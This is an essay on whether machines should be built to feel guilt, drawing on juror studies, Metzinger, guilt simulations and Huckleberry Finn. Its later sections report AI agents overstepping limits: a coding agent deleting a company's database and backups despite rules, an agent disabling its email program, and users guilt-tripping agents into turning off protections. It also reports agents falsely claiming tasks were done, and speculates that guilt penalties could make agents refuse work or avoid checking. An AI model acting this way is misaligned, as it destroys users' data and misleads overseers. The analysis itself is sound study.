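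Courts cannot hold an AI system liable for its share of the blame, because it is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied who is assigned that share instead. The researchers asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI, and about 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that the system could not legally bear any fault, and asked the jurors to divide it again between the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. The table shows three jurors who first divided the fault the same way in a case about a leaked manuscript.

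| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three, at first** | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| **Juror A, afterwards** | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| **Juror B, afterwards** | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| **Juror C, afterwards** | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror A moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Juror B increased everybody's share in proportion. Juror C blamed the company less than before and blamed the victim and the user more.

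In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, at least some of the AI's share of the blame went to the victim or the user. The figure falls to 27% if we count only changes beyond a proportional increase like Juror B's. A company can therefore benefit when people blame its software. One juror gave 65% of the fault to an AI system that had deleted business data and none to the company, because the company was not directly involved.

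A chatbot that sounds guilty might protect its makers from blame, but neither of these experiments tested a display of guilt, and its effect might be small. "I'm so sorry, this was my fault" does suggest that the chatbot acted on its own, and American students in an earlier study tended to hear an apology as an admission of fault. But jurors' blame for the AI was at most weakly related to how much they thought the AI systems they used could feel pain or pleasure (a correlation of .11), and two-thirds rated both capacities at zero. People evidently don't have to believe that a machine has feelings to blame it, so a convincing show of feeling may not add much.

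Other findings suggest that people still consider humans responsible when an AI is involved. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that people held a human more responsible for a bad moral outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, many participants thought that responsibility might lie with the code, the developers or the company, instead of treating the system as a single culprit.

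To test this directly, researchers could show jurors the same case with and without an apology from the chatbot and measure whether the apology reduces the company's share of the fault. The question would matter less if courts treated a company and its AI system like an employer and an employee. Employers are generally liable for an employee's whole share of the fault, so the company would gain nothing in court from a system that took the blame.

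### An apology with nothing behind it

Even if people blame the right party, a machine that acts guilty but feels nothing may deceive them. In *Are emotional robots deceptive?*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh separates three complaints about such machines: that they intend to deceive, that their emotions are not real, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not.

Coeckelbergh thinks the complaint about intention is weak because present robots have no intentions and their designers usually just want people to accept the robots. He concedes that a robot's emotions are artificial but doubts that this always matters. Nobody objects to children's films in which rabbits talk about their feelings. We also judge other people's emotions by how they appear, and he questions whether human emotions express a true inner self. He suggests that we should want emotion that suits the situation,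 and warns that a robot that only followed rules, without at least the appearance of emotion, might be a dangerous "psychopath".

The comparison with films works better for affection or joy than for guilt. A rabbit in a film wants nothing from the child watching it, but an apology is usually a request for something, such as forgiveness or another chance, and the person who hears it may rely on it. If Maya trusts the chatbot with the next taxi because it sounded sorry, and it has not changed, her friend could be stranded again. An appearance of guilt therefore seems fairly harmless if better conduct follows, but harmful if it replaces that conduct.

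Coeckelbergh's practical advice is more cautious than his argument. He thinks people's values may change, but he advises designers who want people to trust their robots today to avoid building ones that provoke these complaints.

### If the guilt were real

Designers could answer the charge of deception by building a machine that really feels guilty, but then they would have created something that suffers. Metzinger (2021), in *Artificial Suffering*, argues that nobody should take that risk at present. The philosopher proposes a worldwide ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. The argument is short:

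1. We should not risk a large increase in suffering without very good reasons.
2. Conscious machines might suffer, perhaps in enormous numbers, and we might be unable to reverse it or even to notice.
3. We have no good theory of consciousness or of suffering, so we cannot calculate this risk.
4. It is unethical to run an incalculable risk of this size, so we should stop until we know more.

Metzinger also lists four conditions that any system must meet in order to suffer, and felt guilt would meet them all.

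| Condition | What it means | In a person who feels guilty |
|---|---|---|
| **Consciousness** | The system has experiences | There is something it feels like |
| **A conscious self-model** | It experiences its states as its own | "I did this" |
| **Negative value** | It wants the state to end | The guilt hurts |
| **Transparency** | It cannot experience the state as merely a representation inside itself | The guilt seems inescapably real |

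A system that fails to meet any one of these conditions cannot suffer. The agents in the population simulations presumably fail to meet the first, so researchers can run them without worrying about making them suffer.

Language models are a harder case. The emotion patterns that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude are some evidence of states that work like negative emotions, but nobody can yet tell whether Claude meets Metzinger's condition of consciousness.

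Metzinger expects artificial suffering to become commercially attractive if it helps machines learn faster by giving them a motive that works in many situations and that they cannot remove. Such a motive is close to what an engineer would want from guilt. Calling the state "guilt" may also make it sound more acceptable than a proposal to hurt a machine whenever it makes a mistake.

Metzinger discusses a suggestion by Agarwal and Edelman that a conscious system could lose only the fourth condition. It would still have a model of itself and avoid negative states, but it would not be trapped in those states, because it would be aware of them as representations. Such a system might register that it had harmed Maya and ought to put things right, without feeling awful. The idea is untested, would probably take more computing power, and depends on Metzinger's theory of the self being correct.

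*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects Metzinger's case for a ban. It says his argument rests on a category error and describes him as predicting an explosion of human-like suffering. If the objection is that machines are the wrong kind of thing to suffer as humans do, it answers only part of his argument. Metzinger says repeatedly that machine suffering could be very different from ours, and his argument requires only that some machines might be able to suffer.

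Step 4 seems more open to doubt. A risk that nobody can calculate might be tiny, and a ban lasting decades could prevent a lot of useful research. Experts also disagree about what produces consciousness, so it is hard to say which projects "knowingly risk" it. Metzinger accepts that better knowledge could end the ban early, but points out that the research needed to understand artificial suffering might be the first to create it.

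Even without a general ban, there is a case against deliberately building painful guilt into machines. Someone would have to decide that a machine should feel guilty, whereas nobody decided this for people. Carlsson asks whether the pain of guilt is a mere side effect of recognising one's own wrongdoing. If it is, designers can try to build the recognition and leave out the pain. If wrongdoers deserve the pain, designers would have to create a being that is likely to do wrong and make sure it suffers for it, when they could have put the same effort into preventing the wrong.

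The safer course is to build functional guilt and be honest about it. A chatbot can admit its mistake to Maya and correct it without claiming to feel terrible, even if she finds this less moving than a heartfelt apology.

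## Is guilt a good starting point for machine morality?

Functional guilt may be the wrong thing to build first, even if it is safe to build. Pereira and Lopes recommend starting with guilt because people everywhere recognise it, it supports cooperation and programmers can simulate it. Even if all of this is true, their conclusion could be false, because programmers must also decide what an agent should feel guilty about.

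In their abstract, Pereira and Lopes say that guilt can be a starting point for research on machine morality. They go further near the end of the chapter, saying that the models prove "that machines must feel guilt" and that engineers must program them to be capable of it.

### What spreads and what to build

The models cannot prove the bold version, because they show only which strategies spread when agents copy whoever earns more, and a strategy's spread is not a reason to build it into a machine. For example, defectors dominated the simulated population when γ was too low, but that does not mean engineers must build machines that defect.

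A company that makes all the robots in a warehouse can get cooperation without guilt by installing plain cooperators, which earn more from each other than reformers do.

Guilt becomes more useful when some agents might defect. Pereira and Lopes have such a mixed group in mind, and they compare its problem of trust to the one caused by human free riders who pretend to be altruistic. A purely trusting machine would do badly in a mixed group, and manufacturers might well copy whichever design earned the most. The simulations are more relevant to this case, but they don't show that guilt is necessary, since tit-for-tat might do just as well.

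The chapter also describes a more elaborate agent than those in the simulations. After betraying a cooperator, this agent imagines what would have happened if it had played differently, then punishes itself and changes its behaviour. The simulated agents do not imagine alternatives, so their success is not evidence for this design.

Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, conclude more mildly from their network simulations that artificial moral agents "may be designed to include guilt" to bring their behaviour closer to what people expect. The models support something like this, since they suggest that agents with guilt can survive among agents without it under some conditions. An engineer who wants guilt for other reasons therefore need not assume it will always be a losing strategy.

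### Guilt needs a standard of wrong

In the simulations, the researchers counted only defection as wrong. If they had counted cooperation as wrong instead, a reformer would cooperate in the first round, lose γ points and defect in the other nine. Its guilt would work exactly as before but would make the agent worse.

A defender could reply that programmers don't have to choose the standard, because selection would remove guilt of this kind. Against an ordinary defector, the reversed reformer loses 1 point by cooperating in the first round and, if γ is 1.1, another 1.1 to guilt. The defector gains 2, so the reversed reformer would not last long. This is a good reply for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but success in a game depends only on what the players earn, so selection would not remove guilt about breaking a price-fixing agreement.

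The modellers' sources also suggest that an agent needs a moral standard before it can feel guilt. Pereira and colleagues quote John Rawls's view that people feel guilty when they act against their "sense of right and justice", which requires them to have such a sense already. Cimpeanu and colleagues draw on the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who describes guilt as a judgement about an earlier judgement. The guilty person thought the act was right at the time and no longer does, so an agent that has never judged anything to be right could not feel guilt in this sense.

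The same difficulty arises with language models that have learned about guilt from human text. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, points out that researchers can check a model's representation of a belief against the facts, but emotions have no direct equivalent of accuracy. The closest equivalent is whether an emotion suits the situation, which depends on values. Researchers might find a strong "guilty" pattern in a model that has just deleted a file. They could test whether the pattern affects what the model does next, but they could not say whether guilt was appropriate without a view about when deleting files is wrong. Zare adds that a system could meet every requirement for a stable character and still organise itself around indefensible ends.

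Pereira and colleagues narrow the problem by considering only guilt over actual harm to others, an idea they take from the philosopher Martin Buber. This is a sensible standard, but someone still has to decide which harms should cause guilt, and how much. A shop that lowers its prices harms its competitors, and a program that deletes an old photograph at its owner's request may upset the other people pictured. The designers of the military robot had to decide how many points of guilt to assign for a civilian's death.

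### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

A standard can also be thoroughly bad. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) discusses an episode from Mark Twain's novel. Huck, a white boy from Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck starts to feel terrible. He asks himself what Jim's owner, Miss Watson, ever did to him to deserve such bad treatment. When Jim says he will arrange to steal his children out of slavery if he can't buy them, Huck is horrified. He decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and at once he feels "light as a feather".

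Huck's guilt meets every requirement of the standard account. He judges that he has wronged Miss Watson, he is so miserable that he almost wishes he were dead, and he wants to put things right, which would mean sending his friend back into slavery. His guilt works as it should, but he learned his morality in a society where people could own other people.

In the end Huck can't bring himself to turn Jim in. Jim calls out that Huck is the only friend he has, and when two men hunting for runaway slaves ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck says the man is white. He believes he has acted weakly and wickedly. Philosophers disagree about whether he deserves praise for doing right against his own moral beliefs. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends him against a critic who thinks he doesn't. The dispute is about how much credit Huck should get, not about whether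 helping Jim was right.

A machine with the moral standards of 1840s Missouri would have added 1 to its guilt count whenever it helped somebody escape slavery. As the count rose, it would have handed over people who escaped more reliably.

Suffering for a standard does not show that the standard is good, either. Bennett also discusses Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps and praised SS generals for carrying out mass murder while remaining "decent fellows". Himmler suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to a divided mind, and Bennett agrees. A sacrifice can convince others that somebody is sincere, but sincerity did not make Himmler's principles any better.

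Bennett recommends checking principles against sympathy, his word for every kind of fellow feeling. If a principle leads to something that people cannot bear to look at, they have a reason to revise it. But he does not think sympathy should always override principle. A mother may have to hand a screaming child to a doctor, however much she pities the child.

Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, doubts that Huck's sympathies can guide him reliably. Later in the novel, Huck and Tom Sawyer could easily free Jim from a locked cabin, but they spend three weeks acting out an escape from an adventure story instead. They fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders and hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which damages his teeth. Huck thinks this works splendidly. Even on the raft, he feels no sympathy for Jim's enslaved wife and children, though he does feel some for the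 man who owns the children. Clarke concludes that Huck's principles have shaped his sympathies, so they cannot reliably correct those principles. He thinks people need to deliberate consciously about right and wrong.

Clarke seems right about Huck, though sympathy did save Jim on the river. In either case, something other than guilt has to correct the standard, because an agent that feels guilty only when it departs from its standard will never feel guilty about the standard itself.

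Huck himself draws a different lesson. He realises that he would have felt just as bad if he had turned Jim in, so he decides to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever "come handiest at the time". His reasoning is sound up to a point. If an agent loses γ points whichever option it chooses, γ makes no difference to the choice. A machine with conflicting standards could likewise lose points for guilt whatever it did, without the guilt helping it choose.

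### Guilt once there are standards

The best reply to this objection is that no other part of morality is enough on its own either. Pereira and Lopes observe that people often know what they should do and then do the opposite. Maya already knew that promises matter, but she needed something to outweigh the better offer, and afterwards something to make her pick up the phone. Guilt can help with both once there is a standard.

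This is a good reason to include guilt, but not to begin with it, because guilt enforces moral standards and an agent needs those standards first. The modest version of the proposal is more reasonable as a research plan. Scientists can study how guilt affects cooperation using a crude standard such as "don't defect", as long as they remember that they chose the standard themselves.

### Does it help that guilt is shared?

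Pereira and Lopes also value guilt because different cultures have it in common. But people can feel guilty about very different things, and so disagree about what to do. Huck Finn felt guilty for helping a man escape from slavery, while an abolitionist in the next state might have felt guilty for not helping.

The same could happen with machines. Suppose one company's office assistant treats telling colleagues about each other's salaries as wrong, while another company's treats keeping salaries secret as wrong. Both may be able to admit faults and make amends in exactly the same way, but when they work together, each will apologise for doing what the other thinks it should have done.

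Even if everyone accepted harm to others as the standard, they might disagree about who counts. Cimpeanu and colleagues cite evidence that people feel guiltier about harming members of their own group than about harming outsiders. A designer who copied human guilt faithfully would also copy this bias into the machine.

An emotion as common as guilt can still help people and machines deal with a wrong once they agree that there has been one. If most people know the sequence of admitting a fault, apologising and repairing the damage, they will find it easier to follow what a machine is doing when it goes through the same steps.

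### How guilt could go wrong in a machine

Guilt can make people miserable, leave them open to manipulation and give them a reason not to look at what they have done. The evidence varies on whether machines would have the same problems.

The evidence is strongest for the risk that others will exploit agents that feel guilt. In well-mixed simulated populations, defectors drive out agents that feel guilty towards everybody. Agents already in use may be exploited in a similar way. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) examines an open-source system that lets a language model remember things, send messages and run programs. It cites reports that people used guilt-tripping and other emotional pressure to make such agents reveal information, turn off protections or continue harmful behaviour.

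These reports are second-hand, and an agent does not need guilt to give in to guilt-tripping. It may have learned from human writing that people usually comply when somebody says "after all I've done for you". But making an agent more sensitive to accusations would probably make it easier to guilt-trip, unless it also checked whether the accusations were true.

Excessive guilt is a real risk for agents whose guilt is a number. For example, suppose an agent earns 1 point each time it tidies a folder and has a 1% chance of deleting something important. If each deletion takes away 50 points of guilt, the agent still gains half a point per folder on average. With a 200-point penalty, it loses a point per folder on average and should refuse to tidy anything.

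For language models, the comparison with excessive guilt is mostly conjecture. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break several OpenClaw agents that had email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. During a conflict about keeping information confidential, one agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its entire email program without properly checking that the information was gone. A person with excessive guilt might overreact like this, but poor judgement would explain the agent's behaviour just as well. Shapira and colleagues state that they make no claims about the agents' inner experience.

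The idea that machines would avoid knowledge of harm is also conjecture, but they could have an incentive to do so. If the folder-tidying agent loses its 50 points only when it discovers a deletion, it loses half a point on average by checking its work and nothing by not checking. An agent that learns from rewards might learn not to check, much as some people prefer not to know whom they harm. Shapira and colleagues found agents that reported finishing tasks when the computer's state showed they hadn't, but these agents may simply have been mistaken.

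Designers could reduce this risk by counting a failure to check as a wrong in itself, or by basing guilt on a record that the agent cannot change. The second precaution matters because the agents in this study could edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions, and an agent with that access could delete the part that produces guilt.

### One deletion and five starting points

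Real agents have already done things that might call for guilt. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor, was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider, and it left some rental firms without records for customers who were arriving to collect their cars.

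According to Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*, the agent apologised when PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked it to explain itself. It wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying." The company recovered its data two days later.

Other users have reported similar accidents. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude also deleted a year of William Baude's lecture notes, then blamed its own carelessness. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reports a separate allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

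The table takes the PocketOS case and compares guilt with four other possible foundations for machine morality.

| Starting point | How it might have prevented the deletion | What guilt would add |
|---|---|---|
| **Empathy** | The agent cares about the people who will lose their bookings | Responsibility for damage that it caused itself |
| **Explicit rules** | The agent must not run destructive commands unless the user asks | A further reason to obey, and a response if it does not |
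| **Learned human judgements** | The agent predicts that people would condemn the deletion | A reason to apply the same judgement to its own past conduct |
| **Written principles** | The agent reasons that it should check before doing anything irreversible | A push to return to the principles after breaking them |

Empathy should arguably come before guilt, since some philosophers think human guilt grew out of it. But nobody at PocketOS was upset until after the deletion, so the agent would have had to imagine people it had never dealt with. Its empathy might also have been as selective as Huck's, and it could have cared about Crane, whose company it was working for, but forgotten the drivers waiting for their cars. Guilt, unlike empathy, depends on whether the agent caused the harm. If a fire at the data centre had caused the drivers the same distress, the agent would have had no special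 reason to make amends.

The agent already had explicit rules. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* reports that, after the deletion, the agent recited a rule against destructive commands and admitted breaking the rules it had been given. Crane says that Cursor's rules and his own company's rules failed at the same time. This supports the idea that a machine, like a person, can have a standard and not follow it. Guilt might have made the agent hesitate, but a cloud provider that required a person's confirmation before deleting backups would have stopped it more reliably.

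Such a safeguard is moral only in its effects. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the philosopher James Moor's classification, in which a safe autopilot is an "implicit" ethical agent, while a "full" ethical agent can make moral judgements and justify them. Dropbox, the online storage service through which Baude recovered his lecture notes, keeps files safe without judging whether anyone was careless. Pereira and Lopes hope for something closer to a full ethical agent, because they want every machine to be able to explain its decisions. Guilt alone would not achieve this, since an agent can lose points for an act without being able to explain what was wrong with it.

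Learned human judgements would give guilt the standard it needs, but they can be unstable. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested seven models and found that inducing positive emotions raised their ratings of how acceptable actions were by up to 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, while negative emotions usually lowered them, by up to 1.15. These shifts reversed up to 20% of the models' yes-or-no verdicts, though more capable models were less affected. Remorse, unlike other negative emotions, made actions seem more acceptable. If this also happened when a model judged its own conduct, a remorseful agent might be too quick to excuse itself. That is conjecture, but researchers could easily test it.

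**Written principles** can cover commands that nobody thought to forbid, and people can read them, argue about them and change them. This makes them better suited than guilt to the kind of deliberation that Clarke thinks Huck needed. But they are not sufficient, since the PocketOS agent ran on a Claude model, which Anthropic trains partly on written principles.

Guilt has most to offer after an agent has failed, a situation that none of these four approaches is mainly about. The PocketOS agent explained itself when Crane asked, but its apology did not restore any bookings. An agent with useful guilt would have told him immediately, helped him look for surviving copies, and asked for confirmation before its next risky command. It should also have stopped running commands until he replied, because an agent that has just destroyed a database by guessing could easily do more damage by guessing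 how to restore it.
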